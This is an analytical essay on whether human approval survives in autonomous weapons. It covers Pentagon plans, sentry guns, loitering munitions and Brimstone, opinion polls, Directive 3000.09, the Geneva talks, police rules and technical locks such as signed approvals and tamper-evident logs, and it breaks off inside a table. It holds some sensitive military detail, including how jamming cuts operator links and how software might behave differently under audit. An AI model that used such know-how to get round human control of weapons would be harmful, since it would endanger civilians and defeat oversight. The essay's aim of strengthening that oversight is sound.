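According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon wants to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working by 1 October. The plan needs legislation, but the project's leaders wrote that if Congress doesn't provide it, Hegseth can delegate the authority he already has.

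In a letter of 19 October, those leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, explained how they plan to spend the money. "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut," they wrote, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. They want to bring companies together with the units that will use the machines, and move funding decisions closer to the front.

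This is a sensible way to avoid paying for robots that fall over, and it would have been a hard test for the Phantom MK-1. It also strengthens the second premise of the competition argument, because a company's income would depend more directly on results. How much pressure that puts on human approval depends on what the judges count as a result.

Suppose two robots compete in an exercise. The first waits for approval, destroys 80 of 100 enemy targets and hits one civilian dummy. The second fires by itself, destroys 95 targets and hits six dummies. If the judges count only destroyed targets, the second robot wins easily. If they deduct points for each dummy, the result depends on how many:

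| Deduction for each civilian dummy hit | Robot that waits for approval | Robot that fires by itself |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 95 |
| 3 points | 77 | 77 |
| 5 points | 75 | 65 |

An exercise without civilian dummies would give the same result as one that deducted no points for hitting them, even if the judges cared a great deal about civilians. Combat is a worse test than an exercise in this respect, because commanders usually find out fairly soon whether a tank is burning, but it can take months to learn who was in the car beside it, if anybody investigates at all. Funding decisions could come long before that.

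Cost adds to the pressure. The command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means spending less to destroy an enemy weapon than the enemy spent on it. Because operators are expensive, a company that needs one for every five robots will look worse on that measure than a company that needs one for every fifty, even if the operator with fifty robots answers their requests too late or without much thought.

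West and Strasiser also want regional commanders to choose their own mix of systems, since the Pacific and Europe present different problems. One commander might insist that a human approve every shot, while another might want robots that keep firing when the enemy jams their links. A company could sell to both by building one robot with an autonomous mode that commanders can switch on or off. It would have a strong commercial reason to do so, but its promise that a human always decides would then depend on a setting the customer controls.

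## Cases in which human control was kept or added

An army that controls the setting can also use it to keep people involved. Several weapons that could find and attack targets by themselves gained an operator, usually because the forces that bought or flew them wanted one. These cases are evidence against the view that autonomy only increases, though most of the makers also kept selling the autonomous mode.

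### Super aEgis II

In 2010, the South Korean arms company DoDAAM finished developing the Super aEgis II, a turret with a 12.7-millimetre machine gun. Its cameras can supposedly detect a person 3 kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres at night. DoDAAM originally meant the turret to do everything by itself, including questioning and warning a person aloud before firing. SIPRI reports that prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards.

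DoDAAM then gave the turret three modes. An operator can unlock the gun with a password and order it to fire, or watch the turret and override it if necessary, or leave it to work unsupervised. According to the company, every user had chosen the mode that requires a password.

The buyers' worry was reasonable. Sentry guns of this kind recognise people mainly by heat and movement, so they can't tell a soldier from a civilian. Waiting for an operator also had few drawbacks for the buyers. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates reportedly use the turret to guard air bases and other important sites. A man walking at 5 kilometres an hour takes 36 minutes to reach the fence from 3 kilometres away, and a car at 60 kilometres an hour takes three minutes. Unless something hides their approach, an operator has time to look at them and call the gate.

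DoDAAM's claim about its users dates from 2015, and those users could have changed the setting since. StrategyPage (2020), a military news site, reported that DoDAAM could modify most of the safety features at a customer's request, so that software would fire the gun after detecting somebody. A few people had entered the forbidden zones around exported turrets, but it was unclear whether a turret in automatic mode had ever shot anyone.

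### SGR-A1

Samsung Techwin built the SGR-A1 sentry gun for the border between the two Koreas. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) describes a robot that could spot an intruder two miles away in daylight, warn him, recognise a surrender, and shoot him from up to 800 metres away if he did not surrender. Accounts differ on whether it needed a person's permission to shoot.

Velez-Green thinks reliable reports indicate that Samsung's gun could fire by itself while an operator watched. He relies partly on a 2007 remark by Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes this to imply that the robot could make the decision. But an engineer might also say this to explain why he had built a gun that couldn't decide to shoot. A study by California Polytechnic State University for the US Office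 of Naval Research is better evidence because it describes an autonomous function.

Samsung Techwin denied that its SGR-A1 sentry robot could fire on its own. The company said in 2007 that a person had to use a key before pressing the fire button, and a spokesman said in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire". SIPRI also lists the SGR-A1 as a gun that could only alert an operator, and reports that each robot needed at least two people, an operator and a commander.

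Velez-Green admits that he can't be sure whether the gun had an autonomous mode. He adds that neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to one, because talk of killer robots on the border had already brought bad press. If he is right, the bad press may have changed only what Samsung said about the gun, or it may have persuaded the company to leave the mode out, and outsiders would not be able to tell which.

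This border is one of the easiest places to justify a gun that fires by itself. The demilitarised zone between North and South Korea is heavily fortified and has very few civilians, though a South Korean village, Daeseong-dong, lies inside it. Velez-Green writes that the zone has no civilians and that Samsung's engineers therefore programmed the robot to treat anyone there as an enemy, which would be dangerous near the village. Velez-Green also argues that a gun that didn't wait for an operator could stop waves of attackers that would overwhelm the people approving each shot, and that this would help deter an invasion. If Samsung's account is true, South Korea had a person approve each shot even where there were very few civilians to hit by mistake.

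It isn't certain that South Korea's sentry guns ever guarded the demilitarized zone. SIPRI writes that the 1953 armistice forbids weapons there, so South Korea never fielded the guns in the zone. The army tried the SGR-A1 in Afghanistan and Iraq instead, and had retired it by 2017. Samsung Techwin, however, told the trade site SourceSecurity that it had successfully deployed the robots "along" the zone. Both accounts could be true if the guns stood just south of the zone. According to SlashGear's *Everything We Know About Samsung's Machine Gun Robots*, the Korean group Hanwha took over Samsung Techwin in 2014, and some of the guns may still be at the border.

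### Harpy and Harop

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes the Harpy, a drone that has attacked radars without an operator since the early 1990s. For its successor, the Harop, IAI replaced the radar-seeking sensor with cameras and added a human operator. In Vayu Aerospace's *IAI's family of loitering attack systems*, a company source says the operator helps to avoid harm to people and things near the target. According to FlightGlobal's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD*, the operator selects targets over a satellite link while the drone circles, which the version of that time could do for up to six hours.

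The change of sensor explains much of the change in control, because a radar can be identified by its signal, while an army truck can look much like a civilian one on camera.

The Harop can still attack some targets without its operator. The War Zone's *Meet Israel’s ‘Suicide Squad’ of Self-Sacrificing Drones* describes a version that can carry a radar seeker as well as cameras and attack radar sites by itself. SIPRI found that armies seemed to reserve the autonomous mode for radars and preferred to have an operator for targets such as armoured vehicles.

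The operator's role is less clear. IAI's *HAROP* (2025), a sales brochure, advertises a "man-in-the-loop attack", but it also describes the weapon as "supervised" by people who may abort the attack if required, which would put them only on the loop. FlightGlobal gives the operator the stronger role of selecting the target. According to SIPRI, the operator can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact.

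Azerbaijan used the Harop against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, reportedly with an operator in the loop. The Harop hit six military targets, including a bus full of volunteers. An operator who could watch the bus and abort the strike presumably meant to hit it, so the case shows more about what people choose to attack than about software mistakes.

IAI added an operator for targets that were hard to recognise, but kept selling a fully autonomous weapon for other targets. In *HARPY* (2025), it still advertises the drone as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system", and the American company Palladyne AI also lists the Harpy as fully autonomous on its product page. The Mini Harpy, a later and smaller drone, combines radar homing with camera guidance by an operator, according to Lappin's *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*.

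### Brimstone

Brimstone is the clearest example of a military paying to restore human control. Britain ordered the missile for use against tanks. The aircrew checked an area for civilians and friendly troops before selecting it, and the missile then searched it by radar for armoured vehicles. It could reportedly reject buses, cars and buildings as targets. Brimstone entered service with the Royal Air Force (RAF) in March 2005, according to CSIS.

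By then Britain was fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan who had no tanks. FlightGlobal reports that the radar seeker was incompatible with the rules of engagement for those wars. Defense Media Network explains that on radar a school bus full of children looks much like a pickup truck full of insurgents, and that the rules required a person to watch the target until the missile hit.

This is consistent with the claim that the missile could reject buses. It could tell a bus from a tank, but that didn't help against an enemy who drove pickups. If the RAF had set it to accept pickups, it might have accepted the bus too.

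In 2007 the RAF urgently requested a version of the missile with a second seeker, which follows laser light reflected from the target. Someone has to keep the laser on the right vehicle while the missile is in flight. RAF Tornado jets carried the new missile from 2008. The head of the RAF, Sir Glenn Torpy, presented it as more capable, although it needed more human guidance. FlightGlobal reported him as saying that the change would "provide more capability against the targets we're up against". A missile that needs human guidance is more useful than one that crews are not allowed to fire, so requiring human approval does not always make a weapon perform worse, contrary to the competition argument.

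The RAF used so many of the new missiles over Afghanistan and Libya that it had to order more. According to UST Media, operators controlled the missiles used over Syria and Iraq from target selection to impact. It attributes the change to the kind of war Western countries were fighting.

The autonomous mode remained available after those wars. MBDA, the missile's European maker, advertised an operator in the loop "to meet restrictive rules of engagement" and also offered a fire-and-forget mode (MBDA 2018). It still lists that mode next to two that use the laser (MBDA 2025). If Britain had to fight an army with tanks, it could let the missile search for them again without buying a new missile.

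### Which conditions would survive a bigger war

The armed SWORDS robots that the US Army sent to Iraq in 2007 are weaker evidence, though they often come up alongside these cases. Soldiers drove these small tracked vehicles and fired their guns by remote control. The Army did not have to turn down an autonomous mode to keep people in charge, so the case shows only that it was willing to use remote-controlled guns.

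In the other cases, most of the pressure came from customers. DoDAAM and MBDA changed products because armed forces wanted a person involved, although Axon paused its Taser drone after its advisers resigned, and Clearpath made its pledge without a buyer asking for one. The armed forces' reasons depended on conditions that a war between armies of similar strength could remove, especially at a front where signals are jammed.

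| Condition | Where it mattered | In a war between equals |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers fear a mistake and the blame for it | Super aEgis II | Weaker, if losing a base seems worse than shooting the wrong person |
| Rules of engagement require a person to see the target | Brimstone | Governments can relax the rules |
| Civilians live among the enemy | Brimstone, Harop | Gone from an evacuated front, but not from a city |
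| Troops could hit their own side | Patriot, Ukrainian recognition software | Stronger, with more friendly troops and vehicles nearby |
| The operator can reach the weapon | Harop | Gone when jamming cuts the link |
| The operator has time to look | Super aEgis II | Gone in a mass attack |

The fear of hitting one's own side is the reason to keep human control that is most likely to last, because even a commander who cares nothing for enemy civilians doesn't want to lose his own tanks. But that fear might not protect anyone else, because an army could put identifying transmitters on its own vehicles and let its robots fire at everything without one.

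The type of link between operator and weapon depends partly on where the weapon is. A turret fixed at an air base can use a cable, which jammers can't block. New Atlas lists a cable as one way to connect the Super aEgis II. A Harop hundreds of kilometres away needs its satellite link. Brimstone's laser guidance doesn't rely on a radio link, but somebody has to get close enough to point the laser, and a strong enemy's air defences may keep the aircraft too far away.

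Engineers can also design a weapon to stop when it loses contact with its operator. Israel's Trophy system protects vehicles by shooting down incoming rockets, and it has to fire far too quickly for a person to approve each shot. According to SIPRI, published details suggest that Trophy shuts down on an uncrewed vehicle if the link to the remote operator fails. The vehicle is then unprotected while the enemy jams the link, which is easier to accept when nobody is inside.

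The American history of such systems shows that restraint can end when the risk to vehicle crews grows, even if the risk to people nearby remains. The United States pioneered these systems, but by 2017 it had never formally bought or fielded one. Its military worried about their extremely short reaction times and about explosions that might kill civilians and friendly soldiers nearby. SIPRI noted that the United States was by then speeding up its efforts to buy them, probably because more of its possible enemies had anti-tank missiles and because of Russian activity in Eastern Europe.

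Ukraine is the best current test of whether human control holds, because it is fighting a large army on a front where signals are jammed. People there still choose most targets, although terminal guidance often makes them choose earlier. Human control has therefore lasted longer than one would expect from the table alone.

### What the public thinks

Public opinion could protect human control if voters punished governments and companies for giving it up. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, offer some evidence. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online for them, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. People rated on a seven-point scale how appropriate it was for AI to do six things for the military:

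- analyse satellite images to find enemy supply routes
- recommend safe evacuation routes during combat
- control drones that disrupt enemy communications
- identify possible targets for future air strikes
- suggest ways to attack during combat
- detect and destroy enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention

The autonomous weapon came last in every country. People in each country also preferred the three non-lethal uses to the three lethal ones, and the margin was wider in Europe than in China and Taiwan.

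The autonomous weapon came last, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, which would put Britain above it, but the middle of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4.) The question described the weapon as a defence system, and the researchers expect that principled objections would count for more with an offensive one.

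A company deciding whether to keep its approval step can't use the survey to learn how much more people like a weapon that waits for approval, because none of the six items is a weapon that fires after a person agrees. The closest one only suggests attacks and leaves people to carry them out. The autonomous system is also the only item in which the AI itself destroys anything, so some people may have rated it lower because it kills rather than because it acts without a human.

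Jungherr and colleagues then looked at what predicted support for all six uses together. For each extra point on a scale of how much AI benefits society, support rose by 0.45 points, and for each extra point of hawkishness it rose by 0.17. Agreement with statements such as that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control barely predicted support. It did predict support for the autonomous weapon alone, but seeing benefits in AI was about four times as strongly associated with that support.

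In the survey, people who saw more risks in AI were slightly more favourable to its military use, which the researchers hadn't expected. One of their explanations is that people who think AI is dangerous may also think their country needs it because its enemies will have it. If so, warnings about powerful AI weapons could increase support for building them. The survey measured opinions only once, so its results can't establish cause and effect.

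On this evidence, the public would probably give a company some credit for keeping a person in the loop, but not enough to outweigh a large contract. The ratings also don't show whether people would change a vote or leave a job over the issue. The survey left out South Korea, which built the sentry guns; Israel, which built the Harpy; and Ukraine, which is now fighting on a front where radio signals are jammed. Bad press about the SGR-A1 seems to have worried Samsung even without a poll, perhaps because a company that sells consumer goods has more to lose from being associated with such a weapon than an arms maker does.

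### Cancelled weapons and older software

The weapons in service don't show the whole trend, because armies also gave up on some autonomous ones. In the 1990s Germany, Britain and the United States began developing loitering weapons that could attack by themselves, somewhat like the Harpy. SIPRI lists several, including the American LOCAAS, developed from 1990 to 2007, the German TARES and the British BLADE. None got beyond research and development. They had technical problems and cost too much, but SIPRI also names the controversy over autonomous targeting as a key reason they were dropped. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it couldn't control at all times.

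These cancellations support both sides. Three rich countries cancelled a weapon they had wanted, so autonomy doesn't always increase. But their withdrawal left the market to Israel, which sold the Harpy and similar weapons to many countries. This fits the competition argument, which predicts such sales when some producers hold back and one doesn't.

The cases of restraint may be unrepresentative too. A company likes to tell reporters that its customers all chose the password requirement, while an army that has switched its guns to automatic has good reason not to disclose it. Unreported cases of restraint would bias the record the other way, and nobody outside the armies can work out which omission is larger.

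The software in most of these cases is also old. Brimstone's radar couldn't tell a school bus from a pickup, and the sentry guns detected little more than warm moving shapes. Camera software in 2026 can easily tell the two vehicles apart, at least in good light. Buyers who wanted human control only because the machine couldn't recognize targets well enough may stop asking for it as recognition improves, and the records rarely show which buyers those were. The Marine Corps' choice of Bullfrog, which has a human approval step, is more recent evidence of demand for human control, though Bullfrog is mainly for shooting at drones.

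## What could bind a developer to its promise

A promise of human control that depends only on what buyers and makers want ends when they want something else. The buyers who asked DoDAAM for a password on its sentry gun, for example, could later ask for a gun that fires automatically. A law, a contract or a lock can make the promise last longer, because somebody then loses money, time or a job if it is broken.

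How much longer a binding device makes a promise last depends on whom it binds, what triggers it, who checks compliance, and how it can be undone. The last is easy to forget, because a rule against firing without approval reads the same whether cancelling it takes one official's signature or a vote in parliament.

### Directive 3000.09 and its exemptions

Directive 3000.09 binds the US Defense Department, not the companies that sell to it. It affects them indirectly, because a weapon that doesn't meet the directive is hard to sell to American forces. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, writes that the directive's procedures are meant to ensure that weapons work as expected, operate only within a set area, let people end an engagement, and resist an enemy's attempts to manipulate them.

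An autonomous weapon usually also needs approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before troops get it. Three officials take part each time, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Among other things, they check that commanders and operators will be able to exercise appropriate judgment, that the testing was realistic and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The 2023 text exempts four groups of weapons from this review:

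- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend a crewed base or vehicle against very fast or very large attacks, by shooting at objects such as missiles
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles by shooting at objects
- autonomous weapons that act on objects by non-lethal means such as jamming

The exemption for crewed bases and vehicles could matter for Bullfrog. If the Marines asked Allen Control Systems to remove the approval step from guns that protect a crewed vehicle against drones, the change probably wouldn't need a senior review as long as a marine could still stop the gun. The gun would still have to pass its tests. Letting the same gun pick out people by itself would need a senior review, because the exemption covers only objects. An army version of the depot's patrol robot would also need a senior review if it fired pepper balls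 at intruders without human approval.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review, apart from the lawyers' part, when a military need is urgent.

The department checks its own compliance. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* says the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive, and to which weapons. A 2023 law requires the department to tell the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, so they may learn of a change only after it takes effect.

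Ash Carter issued the first version of the directive in 2012 as deputy secretary of defense, and a successor can replace it without asking Congress. The current text also doesn't require a person to approve each engagement, so it can't be used to hold a company to a promise that someone always will.

A statute would be harder to undo. Congress could extend its rule for ballistic missile defences, which requires an "affirmative human decision", to weapons that fire at people, but this time it would have to define the decision. Otherwise, an operator who pressed a button every four seconds all night would comply.

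### An order to rewrite it in 90 days

Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026 left Directive 3000.09 in place but loosened some related constraints. It directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. It also set up a board that can waive non-statutory requirements, which could include those in the directive. The board's main job is to clear delays over things like data sharing and security approvals, but the memo also lists slow testing as an obstacle.

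Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, also requires yearly reviews of the directive. The 90-day deadline for the first update passed on 3 September. Officials may have drafted a new version, but the department doesn't seem to have published one, so the 2023 text is still the latest that companies and soldiers can read.

A yearly review could tighten the rules as easily as loosen them, but it makes the directive less effective at holding a developer to its promise. A weapon takes years to develop, and a company that builds an approval step into its firing circuit in 2026 can't know whether that step will count in its favor under the 2029 directive.

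A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Gallego objected that a rushed revision could cut testing, and that a badly tested weapon may kill American troops or civilians in a country that hosts them. The host might then close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy who understood this would have a reason to cause such an accident. If the enemy learned which pattern of heat and shapes made a robot mistake a bus for an armoured vehicle, it could use that pattern to get American forces expelled from the country, even if it lost the battle.

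This argument is clever because it doesn't depend on caring about foreign civilians. It is mostly an argument for careful testing, though, and a well-tested weapon that fired by itself would satisfy much of it. Gallego also asks about changes that would limit commanders' and operators' discretion, but he doesn't ask for a person to approve every engagement.

In his letter, the senator asked Hegseth six questions and requested answers by 26 June. One was whether allies had been briefed about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory. Another was whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon office for such weapons, had any staff dedicated to preventing and responding to civilian harm. A letter from one senator doesn't oblige the department to change anything, and he would need a majority in Congress to force a change.

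### The text from Geneva

A treaty would bind governments, which could bind companies through laws, export licences and purchases. The talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have produced no treaty on autonomous weapons. But on 4 September 2026 the countries taking part, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on a set of elements that a future instrument could contain.

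日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article, gives the measures on human control. Governments should:

- operate the weapons under a responsible human chain of command
- suitably limit the scale of an operation, the types of target, the duration and the area
- make it possible to stop or disable the weapon, as far as feasible
- guard against biased data and models, and against automation bias

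Nothing on the list requires a person to approve each engagement. A base commander could follow most of it without supervising the robot while it operated, by limiting it to armed intruders in one yard for one night and keeping a stop button in the guardroom.

The definition, which is stricter than the measures, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator stepping in. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, the chair of the talks said for the record that "What matters is what a system is capable of doing", whatever its designers intended. The definition might therefore cover a gun with an autonomous mode that software blocks, which Bullfrog probably is.

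The chair's working definition in Geneva makes an exception for attacks in which people choose the specific target and the timing. The chair added that the target may be a particular group, such as one formation, but not a class of targets from which the weapon picks for itself. This is close to the Pentagon's line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, but the timing requirement could lead to different results. If an operator selects a man on her screen and the robot waits two minutes for a clear shot, the Pentagon calls the robot semi-autonomous. Under the Geneva definition, somebody could argue that she didn't choose the timing. Delegations will probably argue about this case if the text ever becomes law.

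The negotiators' deletions matter more to a developer than the text that remains. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped its references to design, development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and narrowed its scope from all international law to the laws of war. Human Rights Watch blames certain states for these changes, including Russia and the United States.

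A rule that covers only use leaves a company free to build and sell the autonomous mode. An earlier draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS, the expert group that ran the talks, would have reached manufacturers a little more directly, since it said that governments should refrain from manufacturing, acquiring or transferring weapons that can't be used in line with the laws of war. Even that would have stopped few products, because a gun that can't distinguish a farmer from a soldier can still be lawful against missiles at sea.

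The loss of predictability also weakens human control. In August the ICRC had called the requirements for testing and predictable behaviour essential to making that control meaningful. An operator who can't foresee what a robot will do when she approves a shot doesn't understand what she is approving.

Governments disagree about what they accepted. Turkey put on record that one of the paragraphs on control doesn't rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection, within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. At a later meeting, recorded in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. If each government chooses for itself, the text adds little to the limits that government already sets for its own forces.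 Austria said at the same meeting that humans must always remain in control, and warned against a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". It also complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the agreed text is non-binding and that the United States had wanted flexibility in the parts on human judgment.

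### From the text to a treaty

On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution urging the convention's members to start negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China abstained. The General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority, but the convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

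When the members met for their review conference from 16 to 20 November, they had several proposals in front of them:

| | What to write | By when | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new, binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | A new, binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
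| What the conference decided | A document whose legal status stays open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued that governments could update a non-binding document as technology changed, and could apply it at once without waiting for ratification. Both points are true, but the same flexibility would make the document easy to weaken. A company that wanted to be bound by its promise would want a document that is hard to change.

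日本時事新聞 notes that the conference failed to adopt even its own agenda and rules of procedure. The expert group will start again in March 2027 and must recommend in its 2028 report whether the document should be a binding protocol. The group can adopt that report only by consensus.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the conference's result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC (2026), however, regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Khaama Press, relying on Reuters, reported in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon.

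The convention worked in 1995, when its members banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them. But a protocol binds only the countries that join it, and 17 of the convention's 128 members had not joined the laser protocol by May 2026. Autonomous weapons are harder to ban because armies have used some of them for decades and several of the governments that would have to give them up voted no in October.

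The countries that want a treaty could write one elsewhere, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. It would bind companies in countries that joined and passed the necessary laws. If Belgium did so, the treaty would cover Sky-Hero, a company there, but Sky-Hero's American owner, Axon, could move the work to the United States.

A company that makes its promise now can't count on a treaty to enforce it before 2028, and probably not for some years after. A treaty about war might also leave out police forces and private guards.

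### Police, cities and Homeland Security

The rule that came closest to deciding a real case about armed robots relied on local approval. Since 2022, California has required police to have a policy on military equipment approved by their elected city or county authority, which reviews it every year. San Francisco's supervisors had to vote on robots with explosives because of this requirement.

Under the policy the supervisors first approved, on 29 November 2022, only a few high-ranking officers could authorise the use of a robot to kill, and only after other tactics had failed or had no chance of working. A week later, after protests, the supervisors temporarily banned the police from using robots to kill and sent the question back to a committee.

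The ban binds only one police force, and the supervisors can lift it with another vote. They voted both ways within eight days, so a company could hardly plan around either result. But unlike Directive 3000.09, the procedure required the police to say publicly what they wanted to do before they did it. If they had needed only their chief's permission, most residents would have learned of the policy from the news after the police had killed a suspect under it.

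The vote was about killing by remote control, so it would not have settled whether a robot may kill without a human decision. State laws on armed drones mostly leave that question open too. North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015, but lawmakers took less-lethal weapons out of the ban before it passed. The law therefore depends on which weapon the drone carries, and it does not prohibit a drone with a Taser. In Massachusetts, a bill first introduced in 2023 with Boston Dynamics' support proposed to ban the sale and use of robots with weapons mounted on them, with exceptions for the military and its suppliers. It would have turned part of the company's sales terms into law, so that prosecutors as well as the company could enforce them.

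Since 2018, federal law has also barred anyone from flying a drone with a dangerous weapon without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration. If a Taser counts as a dangerous weapon, the agency could make human approval a condition of permission for the drone Axon has in mind. It might not, because its main concern is air safety.

Directive 139-08 of the US Department of Homeland Security, which runs the country's border and immigration agencies, forbids officials to rely only on an AI system's output for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or refusals of benefits. American courts treat shooting a suspect as a seizure, so the ban arguably covers a robot that fires at a person only because its software flagged them.

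In September 2026 the department revised the directive. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the department's chief AI officer can now waive "any requirement" in it, including the bans on certain uses. The officer must consult the relevant officials, consider the circumstances and record the technical and operational reasons. A waiver must also be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy.

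That last condition protects people only where some other rule already does. Constitutional limits on police force would still apply, for example, but they require the force to be reasonable, not that a person decide to use it. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said, "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He pointed out that a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date.

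Bowman goes a little too far, because a written waiver leaves a record, and an official who has to sign one may think twice. But if nobody outside the department learns of the waiver, the record will matter only if someone sues or a later official looks for it. A better directive would require the department to publish each waiver within a few days and would cancel it after, say, 90 days unless the department renewed it. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that Homeland Security has armed a robot under this directive or asked for permission to.

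### Contracts and public statements

Sales terms like those for Boston Dynamics' Spot robot are already in use, but they bind only the buyer. The company could write different terms for its next customer.

A contract can hold the maker to its promise only if the other side wants the promise kept. A police force that buys a robot might want that, and its city could insist on it. The contract would require that the robot be unable to fire until an operator approves the shot, forbid the maker to supply software that changes this, and set a penalty if it does. The penalty has to be large, because $2 million wouldn't deter a company with a $50 million order waiting from a buyer who wants the autonomous mode.

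The maker and the buyer can also change a contract whenever both agree, which is the most likely way for an approval step to disappear. To prevent that, they would have to give rights to a third party. An insurer is a plausible candidate because it pays when the robot hits the wrong person. If its policy lapsed as soon as anyone disabled the approval step, the owner would have to explain the change to a company with money at stake. Such contracts exist for other dangerous equipment but are still only a proposal for armed robots.

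A public promise has some legal force by itself. American law forbids companies to deceive their customers, so the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that advertised that a human would decide when its robot fired, then sold one that fired without that decision. Shareholders might also sue. These remedies cover false claims about the current product, but they don't stop a company from taking the promise off its website, as Google did with its pledge on weapons, and then selling a different robot.

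Some makers can also switch off a machine after selling it. In 2022 Russian soldiers took farm machinery from a dealer in occupied Melitopol and shipped some of it to Chechnya, where it turned out to have been locked remotely. A robot maker could likewise disable the robots of a customer who removed the approval step. But the customer may block the signal, and an enemy or a thief who stole the maker's codes could disarm every robot at once. Under NSPM-11, agencies are to use their contracts to rule out this kind of power over American military customers.

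### Locks, signatures and logs

A hardware interlock does not depend on anyone's goodwill. On the depot's robot, the main computer would have no wire to the launcher's valve. A separate circuit would open the valve, and only the operator's approval could close that circuit. Interlocks are common on presses and industrial robots, where they cut the power if someone opens a gate.

The operator isn't standing beside the robot, so her approval has to travel by radio, and the circuit needs to know that it really came from her. A digital signature can do this. She carries a small device containing a secret key, and the firing circuit stores the matching public key. When she presses the button, the device signs a message *m* that names the robot, the target, the number of shots, an expiry time and a serial number. The circuit releases the launcher only if three conditions hold:

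1. The signature on *m* matches the operator's public key.
2. The expiry time hasn't passed.
3. The circuit hasn't seen this serial number before, so nobody can record an old approval and replay it.

Phones and cars already check signatures on their software in this way, and American nuclear weapons have had coded locks since the 1960s. Requiring a signed approval for each engagement by a robot is mostly a proposal. One weakness is that the circuit can check that she approved "target 14", but it has to rely on the robot's computer to identify who target 14 is. Including the camera image in the signed message would at least preserve a record of what she saw.

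A log would let others check later. Deleting one embarrassing line from an ordinary log is easy. In a tamper-evident log, each entry carries a short fingerprint computed from its own contents and from the fingerprint before it:

*hₙ* = H(*hₙ₋₁*, *eₙ*)

Here *eₙ* is the new entry and H is a function for which nobody can practically find two inputs with the same result. If the owner changes entry 300, every later fingerprint changes too. The owner could recompute them all, so the robot has to send its latest fingerprint to somebody else, perhaps every hour. The recomputed fingerprints then won't match the ones already sent. Public logs of websites' security certificates work on a similar principle. Tasers also record their trigger pulls, but a police force normally holds those records itself.

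An auditor can catch some omissions from a log by counting ammunition. If the depot bought 500 pepper balls and has 440 left, but the log shows 52 shots, eight pepper balls are unaccounted for.

The auditor should also test the robot by withholding approval. Suppose it meets 300 staged intruders and never fires. A robot that fired without approval in 1 per cent of such cases would pass all 300 tests only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So the true rate is probably below 1 per cent, provided the robot behaves the same way outside the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did not, because their software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while a test was running. The auditor therefore also needs to open the robot and inspect its wiring, which tells her more than another 300 trials would.

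### The depot robot with all of it

Suppose the depot's owner and the robot's maker accept all these measures. The firing circuit is separate from the main computer and has no autonomous mode. To fire, the operator holds down a button, and her device sends a freshly signed approval every second. If she lets go, or a jammer cuts the link, the launcher stops within about a second. This also solves most of the problem of the man who sits down and puts up his hands, because she no longer has to withdraw an approval she gave two minutes earlier.

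Nobody can change the circuit's software without two signatures, one from the maker and one from an independent auditor. The log's fingerprints go to the insurer every hour. The auditor visits twice a year without warning, and the insurance lapses if she finds the circuit altered. An interested party would then have to do the following to get rid of the human decision:

| Who wants it gone | What he would have to do | Who would probably notice |
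|---|---|---|
| The owner | Rewire the launcher, or build something that presses the button | The auditor, from the wiring or the log |
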